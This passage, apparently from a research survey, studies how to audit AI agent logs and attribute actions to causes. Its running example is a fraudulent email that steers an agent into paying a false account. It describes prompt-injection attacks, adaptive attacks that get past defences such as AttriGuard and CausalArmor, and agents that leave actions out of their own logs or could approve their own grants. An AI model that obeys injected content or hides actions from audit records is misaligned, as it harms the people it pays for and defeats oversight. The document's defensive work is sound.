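The reverse inference fails, though, because a score of 0 for one run doesn't rule out a step as a cause. In the one run in ten where the fourth step reversed the value, changing the retrieval pushes the outcome up through one path and down by the same amount through the other. The retrieval then scores 0 even though it acted through both paths. This cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, so it may be rare in practice.

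Shah handles the same difficulty by naming the latest step that still changes the outcome when redrawn. When Mahale tried both rules on his chain, they gave different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule identified the step that carried out the action, while Mahale's usually identified the retrieval. Both rules are defensible, so anyone who reports "the step responsible" has to say which rule they used.

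Reusing the draws is also not fully defined. A sampler turns a random number into a token, and when two prompts give different probabilities, there are several ways to match their draws. In one of Mahale's tests on synthetic distributions over 32 tokens, a common method gave both branches the same token 41% of the time, and the best possible method did so 82% of the time. What "would have happened in this run" therefore depends partly on the choice of matching method, which the model's probabilities don't determine.

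A saved state can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an environment with simulated tool failures at 24 points, using a fixed program in place of a model. Restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was faithful. But the copies differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the snapshot had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Restoring that position made all 24 points match. The final scores never differed, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences change a model's behaviour.

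### How one missing field can block a verdict

Whether a payment complied with a rule is often an easier question, because the answer depends on facts that somebody could have written down. Nian and colleagues turn their five audit questions into five dimensions that describe what the records need:

- *Action recoverability*: the relevant actions are in the log with enough detail to reconstruct them.
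- *Lifecycle coverage*: the log shows phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs.
- *Policy checkability*: the log has the fields an auditor needs to decide whether the agent complied.
- *Responsibility attribution*: an auditor can follow the chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task.
- *Evidence integrity*: nobody can change the log unnoticed.

The first dimension has separate measures for whether an action appears and for how much of its detail is kept. A default OpenTelemetry trace of the invoice run would do well on the first measure because it lists every tool call, but badly on the second because it omits the arguments.

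The fourth is harder than it looks. When several components produce an outcome together, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that links two components if one's output influenced the other's action. The auditor has to establish that influence before drawing the link. Nian and colleagues accept that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents is still largely unsolved.

Nian and colleagues' proposition is about the third dimension and generalises the case of the unlogged telephone call. It states that a policy is undecidable if one of its required fields is missing from every record that could help decide it. This follows directly from their definition, under which a policy is decidable only if the log supplies all its required fields.

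This definition seems slightly too strict. Suppose the furniture maker's rule requires a manager's signature as well as the call, and the log shows that the manager refused to sign. The payment broke the rule whether or not anyone made the call, so an auditor can decide the case without the field that records the call. The auditor would need that field only if the manager had signed. The proposition is safer if "required" means "required in the case at hand".

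According to Nian and colleagues, an investigator can't recover a field that left no trace in the surviving material. Signing an old log helps little, because the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Companies usually make claims about many actions at once, for example that a person approves every external email. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls such a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records.

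An auditor gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action followed the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The proofs distinguish two kinds of record-keeper. The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take. A *second writer*, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter its records. A decision rule is *sound* if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

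The other results follow from a short lemma. Suppose two histories are possible and the auditor would read the same records in both, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must then return "undecidable". Because the records are the same, the rule gives the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true.

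Zhao draws three results from this, the first about coverage. If an auditor reads only the agent's own log and every entry conforms, the agent could still have sent a forbidden email and left it out. The log would be the same either way, so no sound rule can use it to establish that the agent sent no forbidden email. To establish that, the auditor needs a second record, not written by the agent, that would have shown the email.

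The result on authorisation works the same way. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with its important arguments, such as the recipient. If only the agent's log contains the approval, or the second writer's record omits the recipient, the same records could exist even if no person had approved that action.

Signatures and hash chains expose later edits to a log, but they don't prove that the log is complete. If an action was never logged, the other entries still pass every check.

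Refuting a claim about every action takes much less evidence than supporting it, because one authenticated exception is enough, while support requires evidence about all the actions. Suppose the policy requires a *grant*, a recorded permission that an authorisation server issues for a stated action. If the records show an action in scope and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then the action happened without permission in every history that fits the records, whatever they show about other actions.

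### The March emails

Zhao applies the method to a made-up example, without running an agent. In the example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version of this statement covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. A signed-in person must have approved a grant covering each email before it was sent, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. This version claims less than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once.

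The auditor has three logs, written by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway. For email tx-19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the hash match in all three logs, so this email conforms.

Email tx-23 went to a press address two days later. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat interface under a user's name, but neither that log nor the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has a grant for the email. The email violated the policy, which contradicts the whole March claim. The user may still have intended to send it.

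For tx-31, the agent's log records no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. If the lost hour had fallen shortly before tx-23 instead, the missing log might have recorded a grant for tx-23, and the one definite finding against the claim would have become undecidable.

Finally, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three and passes its checks. The server has no grant for the fourth email. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and a person may have sent this one from the same account, so the auditor can't decide whether it is another violation until some other record shows who sent it. If the gateway recorded which program had connected to it, the auditor would probably know who the sender was.

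### How much depends on the assumptions

The most questionable assumption is that the audited party never invents actions, but the impossibility results hold without it. If the party could invent actions as well as omit them, more histories would fit the same records, so a sound rule would return "undecidable" at least as often. The proof about authorisation already allows for false approvals in the agent's log.

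The contradiction does need it, because the agent's own entry is what identifies the agent as the sender of tx-23. If that entry might be false, tx-23 is in the same position as the fourth email. A company has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so this may not matter much with one agent and one operator. It matters more when two suppliers' agents share a task and each supplier wants the other to pay.

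A harness can also break the assumption by accident if it alters a call before running it, as Claude Code's command tool sometimes did. A log entry copied from the model's request then describes an action that never ran in that form.

The assumption about the second writer is stronger. Another team runs the gateway and the authorisation server in Zhao's case, but both belong to the same firm as the agent, which may not satisfy an outsider. The finding on tx-23 also depends on an entry being absent from the server's log, so somebody has to show that the log is complete. A policy that banned emails to the press would avoid this problem, because the violation would then be an entry in the gateway's log instead of a gap in the server's.

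The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. This is risky with agents, because an agent that controls a user's browser might be able to approve its own grant. Zhao presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and didn't test the method.

Suppose all the assumptions hold for the furniture maker, and the company required every payment to have a grant naming the account. The bank is a natural second writer, since every payment goes through it. The bank's record and the payer's log entry would both show the payment to the account ending 4471, while the complete grant log would show no grant for that account. Together, these records would contradict the claim that somebody had approved every payment. The auditor could reach this verdict without reading the fraudster's email, and it would be the same if the payer had made up the account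 number.

Conversely, if the email had fooled the bookkeeper into approving a grant for the new account, every record would conform and the claim could be supported, even though the money went to the fraudster. The theorems are about whether the logs captured actions and whether those actions had permission. Zhao says that no record can show what the approver understood, and leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

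The reasoning behind the same-records lemma also applies to causes. Two different models could have produced the furniture maker's log word for word. Without the email, one would have used the account on file, and the other would have opened a second email with the same false number. The but-for test gives different results for the two models. So however many second writers confirm the payment, no sound rule based only on the log can determine whether the email caused it. That requires running the agent again.

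## Experiments that trace influence while an agent runs

The money has usually gone by the time an investigator reruns a payment decision, so security researchers have built systems that look for the source of an action while the agent is working, or in the log straight afterwards. Some of these systems label every piece of data with its source and carry the labels forward. Others use removal tests, which rerun a decision with retrieved content weakened or deleted. Most of this work aims to stop prompt injection, and most of the experiments count how many attacks succeed, so a system can score very well without identifying the right cause.

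### Why labels spread to everything

*Information-flow tracking* is an established technique in computer security. Each piece of data carries a label for its source, and the output of any operation takes the combined labels of all its inputs:

```
labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ ... ∪ labels(input n)
```

This labelling works well in an ordinary program, because an instruction that adds two numbers reads only those two numbers. But a language model reads its whole context window every time. Once the furniture maker's reader has opened the fraudster's email, everything it writes carries the email's label, even the £8,400, which it may have copied from the register. The payer reads the reader's message, so every argument of send_payment carries the same labels: bookkeeper, orchestrator, register, email and balance check.

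The labels also never go away, because each new prompt contains the previous one. If the payer then paid nine other suppliers, those payments would carry the email's label too. Security researchers call this *label creep*. A rule against payments influenced by email would block all ten, and an investigator who already suspected the email would learn nothing from finding its label on them.

### Planning before reading

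CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), limits label creep by keeping untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. That model reads the user's request and plans which tools to call and where their arguments will come from. A second, restricted model handles the untrusted content. Before each tool call, the system checks whether the tool may receive data from the sources of its arguments.

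For the invoices, the plan might be to read the register, get each supplier's bank details from its latest email and pay. No email could add a payment, because the plan would be complete before any agent opened one. The design therefore guarantees that the choice of action comes from the bookkeeper's request, so nobody has to infer it. The account number would still come from the email, but it would carry the email's label when it reached send_payment, and a rule could block it there. Without such a rule, the fraudster would get the money, though the log would record where the number came from.

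However, the agent completes fewer tasks with CaMeL. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the retrieved content contains injected instructions. No attack succeeded against CaMeL. But when no attack was present, the agent completed 38% of its tasks with CaMeL and 58% without it using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 37% and 60% using Llama 3.3 70B. Under one type of attack, the Gemini agent averaged 165 seconds per task with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

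These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, but their direction is unsurprising, because an agent can't plan around something it hasn't read. If a user asks it to follow the instructions in a landlord's letter, for example, it can't plan those steps before reading the letter. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), which also presents a competing system, cites a result of 0% completed tasks for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

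Fides (Costa et al., 2025) labels data for confidentiality and integrity while the agent runs and applies a policy to its tool calls, so broad labels cause problems only at calls the policy restricts. This is a sensible way to enforce a policy, but it still leaves an investigator with several labels on one payment.

### Looking for the source's content in the action

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) narrow the labels by comparing texts. Their system, NeuroTaint, audits the logs of finished runs. A policy file lists the *sources*, tools whose output an attacker might control, and the *sinks*, tools that can do damage, such as send_payment. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run and stores labels with anything the agent saves to memory. If the reader had put the false account number in a shared supplier file, the label would still be attached when next month's run retrieved it.

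For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint looks for the source's content in the arguments. It tries four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Do the arguments contain a random marker that NeuroTaint attached to the source when the agent read it?
2. Do the two texts share enough of the same wording?
3. Are they similar in meaning, according to a small model that turns each text into a vector?
4. Are the arguments similar to any one chunk of the source? This catches a single bad paragraph in a long web page.

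If all four fail, the source may still have influenced the decision to call the tool. NeuroTaint then replaces the source's content with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call anyway. This resembles a removal test, but in the prompt Cai and colleagues publish, the model predicts the agent's behaviour instead of the agent being run. The model also gives a confidence score, which they warn is not a calibrated probability.

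The first check needs a marker that was in place before the run, so it can't be used on a log from a company that hadn't installed NeuroTaint. The other checks could still work if the log includes the content.

### A benchmark that scores influence itself

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled influence from source to action, so they built one called TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, the design calls for the source to reach or influence the sink. In the other 200 it doesn't, although many of these scenarios also contain both a source and a sink. They ran each scenario five times, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with Fides:

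| | Influence found, of 200 cases | False alarms, of 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| Fides | 108 | 106 |

Fides does no better than chance here. In this comparison it treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence of influence, which is the label creep problem again. The comparison may be a little unfair, though. Fides flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses, and that looks more like a problem with the setup than with the method.

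On InjecAgent, a benchmark that labels whether the agent did something unsafe, Fides has an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.993 and NeuroTaint has 0.994. On TaintBench, their scores are 0.522 and 0.928. So a system can be nearly perfect at detecting unsafe actions and still do poorly at establishing whether a given text influenced them.

TaintBench is also limited because it labels each scenario by its design, not by what happened in a particular run. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, the share of cases that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues think stronger models stop some attacks before they reach the sink, so many of the "missed" cases probably involved no influence. Rerunning each scenario with and without the source would give better labels.

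The scores are also for whole scenarios, so they don't show how often NeuroTaint would choose correctly between two suspicious emails. NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time and reports the one with the highest score, or both if the action needed both. If either email alone would have been enough to cause the action, it could miss both.

Most of the false alarms came from scenarios where the action was on the same topic as the source, or where the model could already have known the information. The invoice could cause a similar false alarm. NeuroTaint would correctly match the account number to the email, but it could also match the £8,400 to the email even if the reader had copied that figure from the register.

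The audit adds 0.25 seconds per execution on average. Because it happens afterwards, it doesn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completes.

### Asking the model where each argument came from

Sequeira and Iqbal's system, Agent-Sentry, has the agent's model report where each tool argument came from and whether the model copied it, derived it or made it up. The system adds fields for this information to every tool and removes those fields before the tool runs.

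Wang and colleagues would call these declared relations, the kind they trust least. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust them either, so Agent-Sentry also searches the untrusted content for the value. If the model attributes an account number to the user but the same number appears in an email, the search reveals the mismatch.

Agent-Sentry then decides whether to allow the call. A classifier compares the order of the tool calls and the sources of the arguments with those in earlier runs. If the result is unclear, the system checks sensitive values such as account numbers against a list from earlier legitimate runs. Any remaining cases go to a language model, which compares the call with the user's request.

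Sequeira and Iqbal tested this on 5,380 recorded runs by seven simulated agents, 2,081 of which contained a successful attack. The best version blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the ordinary runs, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. On 670 runs of the original benchmark tasks, it blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed about 95% of ordinary runs. The results were weakest for agents that work with GitHub issues or shopping sites, where ordinary tasks often need values from untrusted content. These figures come from recorded runs, so they don't measure how many tasks a live agent would complete. They also don't measure how often the model reported the right source.

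An injected instruction can cause an action without supplying any of its arguments, but the design assumes that at least one argument always comes from an untrusted tool. Suppose an email persuades the agent to pay an invoice three weeks early, and the agent takes the amount and the account from the company's own register. Every argument has a trusted source, but the email caused the payment. NeuroTaint has a separate check for this kind of influence, and 40 of TaintBench's 200 positive scenarios depend on it. Agent-Sentry's classifier might still detect an unusual order of tool calls, but the argument sources wouldn't help.

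Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge another weakness that matters a lot for the furniture maker. Their language model looks for commands where it would expect ordinary information, so it can't reliably block a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number. The fraudster's email is very similar to such an invoice. Agent-Sentry might allow the payment while correctly recording that the number came from an email. It would have failed as a defence, but an investigator would have the record that was missing from the furniture maker's log. The reader would need to pass the source along with its message, because otherwise the payer could record only the reader as the source.

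### AttriGuard: weakening the content and deciding again

AttriGuard, from He and colleagues, is a removal test that runs before each tool call. It classifies a call as *intent-supported* if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far, and as *observation-driven* if it depends on retrieved content more than the task warrants. A web page can supply facts and values for a call without making it observation-driven, as long as the page doesn't steer the agent.

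He and colleagues express this as a *control effect*:

```
control effect = log P(call | original content)
               − log P(call | content that informs but does not steer)
```

If the model makes a call with probability 0.96 whether or not the content can steer it, the control effect is 0. If the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.02 when the content can no longer steer the model, the effect is ln(0.96/0.02), or about 3.9.

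Nobody can measure the second probability exactly, because nobody has a perfect version of the content with the steering taken out and the information left in. An investigator can't just delete the passages that caused the call, either, since finding those passages is the purpose of the test. AttriGuard avoids this circularity by weakening all the retrieved content in the same way, whatever the call. It works as follows:

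1. The agent reads the original content and proposes a tool call, which AttriGuard holds back.
2. Another model rewrites the retrieved content. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and instructions into third-person statements. "Use the account ending 4471" would become "The text says to use the account ending 4471". A stricter setting also weakens any reasons, so that a claim that a step is required becomes a claim that it is relevant.
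3. The agent's model decides again, using the weakened content and an exact copy of its own earlier actions. Fixing the earlier actions stops small differences between the two runs from building up.
4. AttriGuard compares the results. If the second decision includes the same call with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If it doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

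The agent keeps working from the original content because the rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues made an agent act on the weakened content instead, it completed 62% of its tasks rather than 71%. Rewriting only the structured data let 12% of attacks succeed, while rewriting the instructions as well stopped them all.

The main tests by He and colleagues used four models, 92 user tasks and 882 combinations of a task with an attack. AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed types of attack to zero or nearly zero. The researchers then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 with Llama 3.3 70B.

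All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker had removed the commands and left only a hint that the site had more information, which a helpful agent might reasonably follow up. He and colleagues say the attribution isn't incorrect in these cases, because the visit could plausibly be part of the user's task. That's right by their definition. But the agent presumably wouldn't have visited the site without the hint, so the hint passes the but-for test. An action can therefore be "intent-supported" and still depend on retrieved content.

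### CausalArmor: leaving out one item at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, leave items out completely instead of rewriting them. They do this only at *privileged actions*, which have serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or running code. For each item X in the context and each proposed action Y, CausalArmor calculates a score:

```
score(X) = [log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)]
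           / length of Y in tokens
```

CausalArmor scores the user's request and each tool result. In an ordinary run, the request should have the highest score. If a tool result scores higher, CausalArmor treats it as a likely injection, although the operator can adjust the margin. Kim and colleagues compare the two scores because a low score for the request may only mean that the agent has lost track of its task. When CausalArmor flags a tool result, a language model removes any instructions from it, and the agent decides again.

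Commercial providers often don't return the probabilities that the formula needs, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, even when the agent runs on Gemini or Claude. They cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.94 between scores from models that differed tenfold in size, and they tested their own substitution by checking whether attacks still failed. The substitute scores seem good enough for a defence, but they are much weaker evidence about one disputed payment, because they measure an email's influence on Gemma rather than on the model that made the payment.

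The results below are from AgentDojo. Attack success is averaged over four types of attack for AttriGuard and three for CausalArmor. Times are relative to an undefended agent, measured under attack for AttriGuard and without an attack for CausalArmor, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable.

| Method and agent's model | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed without an attack, before → after | Relative time |
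|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 2.9 |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.3 |
| CausalArmor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% → 0.2% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.3 |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.2 |

The two stronger models completed six or seven percentage points fewer tasks with CausalArmor, although Kim and colleagues describe it as preserving the agent's usefulness. They also tested it on 115 shopping tasks from DoomArena, a harder benchmark in which the attacker reads the conversation and can change the shop's database. With Gemini 3 Pro, attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, completed tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 38% longer.

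### Influence that outlives its source

After CausalArmor cleans a tool result, it also substitutes a placeholder for the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that result. This step is important for anyone who wants to run a removal test on an old log.

Kim and colleagues use a simulated banking task to show why the placeholder step matters. The agent reads a file containing an injected instruction and, in its reasoning, accepts the instruction as part of the job. Removing the instruction from the file doesn't stop the agent from making the unauthorised payment, because it is still following its earlier reasoning. Without the placeholder step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

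An investigator who deleted only the file from this log would see the agent make the same payment and might conclude that the file had no influence. They would also have to delete whatever the agent wrote under the file's influence, such as reasoning, notes and messages. But it's often unclear which text that is, and deleting everything after the file may remove legitimate steps too. Restarting the agent from just before it read the file avoids this problem, but requires a more complete saved log.

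AttriGuard has a related limit because it keeps the agent's earlier actions word for word when it repeats a decision. If an email influenced an early step that led to the payment, that step is still in the context for the repeated decision. The test therefore measures only the influence that retrieved content has on the latest decision beyond its influence through earlier actions.

### The invoice under both removal tests

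Suppose a single agent had read the bookkeeper's request, the register and the email in one prompt. The probability of the disputed call is the probability of making a payment multiplied by the probability of choosing the account ending 4471, given a payment. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each item's score splits into a part for the action and a part for the account. Here are some invented probabilities, with the scores before dividing by length:

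| Item removed | P(payment) | P(account 4471, given a payment) | Action part | Account part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | | | |
| Request | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Email | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

CausalArmor uses only the total, so it would flag the email. That is correct for the choice of account, but the total doesn't show that the email had no effect on whether to pay. An investigator could report the two parts separately without any extra runs.

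Logarithms also make the total very sensitive to the probabilities of rare events. If, without the email, the agent would have chosen the account ending 4471 in 2% of payments instead of 0.1%, the email's score would fall to 3.9. The request would then have the higher score, so CausalArmor wouldn't flag the email, even though the email raised the chance of choosing that account from 2% to 98%. It's better for an investigator to report the probabilities themselves.

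A genuine email from Marlow Timber with new bank details would get the same score as the fraudster's, because the agent would depend on it just as much. The score identifies where the account number came from, but someone still has to check whether the email was genuine.

AttriGuard would probably classify the same payment as intent-supported. Its rewriting keeps facts, so the weakened email would still contain the false account number, and the agent would probably pay that account again. Both tests are working as intended. CausalArmor tests whether the agent's action depended on the email, while AttriGuard tests whether it depended on the email's instructions. Any report of a removal test should therefore state exactly what the investigator removed.

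He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets content that an attacker can change entirely determine a critical argument. They say causal attribution can't verify whether the content is authentic in such cases. The orchestrator did something similar when it told the payer to pay what the reader sends.

In the actual run, the payer never saw the email, so a removal test on its decision could lead only to the reader's one-line message. The investigator would then have to rerun the reader without the email, give the payer whatever message the reader produced, and see which account the payer paid. The AttriGuard and CausalArmor experiments don't cover this, since their benchmarks test one agent at a time. TaintBench has 30 scenarios in which information passes between sessions or agents, and NeuroTaint apparently missed only two of them. That's encouraging, but the sample is small, and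 the figure combines scenarios that cross sessions with scenarios that cross agents.

### What a blocked attack is evidence of

A low attack rate doesn't show that a system found the right cause, because a defence can stop attacks about as well without looking for the cause. Kim and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, which has a language model remove suspicious instructions from tool results without attributing the action to anything. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 0% and 0.63% of attacks succeeded against PromptArmor, depending on the type of attack, compared with 0.40% to 0.62% for CausalArmor. Attribution did help in other ways. Without an attack, CausalArmor added 30% to the running time, compared with 144% for PromptArmor, and the agent completed 56% of its tasks with CausalArmor and 41% with PromptArmor.

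A false attribution may also go unnoticed. For example, CausalArmor might flag both the injected email and a harmless web page, and the model might remove the instructions from each. The attack would fail and the benchmark would record a success, even though one of the two flags was wrong. The agent might then fail to complete its task, but nobody would count that as an attribution error.

Of these experiments, only TaintBench scores influence directly, and Cai and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the system that did well on it. Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint, Agent-Sentry and Fides as unrefereed preprints and CaMeL as peer-reviewed. An independent test with several plausible sources in every run would be much better evidence.

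### Rerunning an old decision

A defence tests each decision while everything it needs is still in memory. An investigator may start months later and can test only what somebody saved. For a single decision, that means:

- **The exact model version.** A provider may later put a different model behind the same name or withdraw the old one.
- **The full context**, in the order and form in which the harness sent it. If the harness had shortened the history, the investigator needs the shortened version, and an encrypted item may be usable only with the provider's help.
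- **The tool outputs as the agent received them.** Opening the web page again, or checking the balance again, may give a different answer.
- **The sampling settings**, such as the temperature and any random seed.
- **The harness version.** AttriGuard, for instance, adds an instruction about when to group tool calls, and Agent-Sentry adds fields to every tool. Leaving these out changes the prompt.

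Logs made with default telemetry settings lack most of the context, so they can't support a removal test. Investigators also need to record their own tools. He et al. warn that updating the model that rewrites the content could change their results.

Even a complete log contains only the outputs of steps the agent took in the original run. Suppose that, without the email, the payer would have looked up Marlow Timber in the supplier records, which it didn't do originally. The test can show that the payer would have acted differently, but not which account it would eventually have paid, unless the company can restore the supplier records as they were that day.

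The same settings don't guarantee the same answer, either. He et al. set the temperature to 0, fixed the random seeds and, where possible, allowed only the most likely token. They still saw occasional differences between runs. They think the main reason is that providers may send requests to different versions of the model or different hardware. Sequeira and Iqbal avoid the problem by feeding the same recorded runs to each version of their system. That's a fair way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show what an agent would have done without the email, because the agent makes no new decisions when a recording is replayed.

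One repeat is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an agent makes a legitimate call in 98% of runs. AttriGuard repeats each decision once, so this call would fail the comparison about 2% of the time. If a task needs 18 such calls and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. The judge would accept calls where only the arguments had changed, but not those where the tool was missing. Something similar may have happened on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls. AttriGuard reduced the share that Llama 3.3 70B completed there by roughly 20%, which He and colleagues attribute to unstable behaviour between the two runs.

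An investigator can rerun the decision many times because no payment is waiting on the result. They should first rerun it with nothing removed, to see how often the saved context produces the logged action. Suppose the payment to the false account appears in 12 of 20 reruns with the email and in none of 20 without it. That is strong evidence that the email raised the probability of the payment. The size of the effect is less certain, because seeing no such payments in 20 reruns is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 14% without the email. More reruns would narrow that range but, as the earlier bounds showed, may not show whether the email was necessary in the original run.

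If the provider has withdrawn the model, a rerun on its successor doesn't test the original. Even if both models make the logged payment when given the full context, they might act differently from each other once the email is removed. A company that expects disputes over payments would do better to run its removal tests within days of a payment, while the original model is still available, and keep the results with the log.

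## Benchmarks for finding the responsible step in a finished log

A removal test needs the original model and its saved context, but many investigators have only the finished log. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether a language model can read such a log and identify the agent and the step that made the task fail. They call this *failure attribution*. Their labeled test sets and scores give some idea of how far to trust an account based only on reading a log. On the first of these test sets, the best method so far identifies the right step in about half the logs.

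### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a mistaken step in a failed run a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct step would have made the run succeed. In this hypothetical, everything before the step stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. The task is to find the earliest decisive error in the run and the responsible agent, which is the agent that took that step.

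*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists share. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table that ranks *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the top ten and included the eleventh film instead. At step 19, the system answered five, when the right answer was six. The decisive error was at step 16, although the failure became visible at step 19.

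This is the but-for test applied to an agent's step instead of an input, and it has the same problem when causes overlap. If either of two unrelated mistakes would spoil the answer on its own, correcting one would not fix the answer, so neither is decisive unless adjusting the later steps also repairs the second mistake. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions adjust "to ensure correctness", which may mean that the second mistake is repaired too. But if correcting the first mistake in a run also removes every later one, the first mistake is always the decisive one.

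The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, each for a single question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled them. Each marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. It took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a log. Nobody reran the systems, so the labels record what the experts thought a corrected run would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection to labelling finished transcripts therefore applies to these labels as well as to the methods scored against them.

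### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

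Here are the percentages of correct answers when the model doesn't know the right answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

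On the assembled teams, all three methods did worse than chance at finding the responsible step when they weren't given the task's correct answer. Giving them the answer helped, and the step-by-step method's accuracy rose to 25.5%. On the Magentic-One logs, having the answer made little difference to step accuracy.

On average, reading the whole log found 53.5% of the responsible agents, and going step by step found 14.2% of the responsible steps. These are the paper's headline figures, but no single method achieved both. Combining the two methods found 57% of the agents and 12.3% of the steps on Magentic-One's logs, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

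Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the pattern. A model that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents' behaviour but has trouble locating a particular step in a long text. A model that goes step by step examines each step closely but has to judge it before seeing what happens next. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors.

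The methods did better in aggregate. Each correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error across all the Magentic-One logs. An engineer could use that result to choose which agent to improve, but it would not help a supplier in a dispute over one payment.

### What fuller logs add

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the responsible step from outputs alone. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from three systems. Each log includes the full input to every step, any tool records and a description of the system. It also comes with an environment in which researchers can rerun the system.

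Their best method for reading logs gives a model tools to search the trace. Telling it the right answer to the original task as well, they measured how much the extra information helped:

| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

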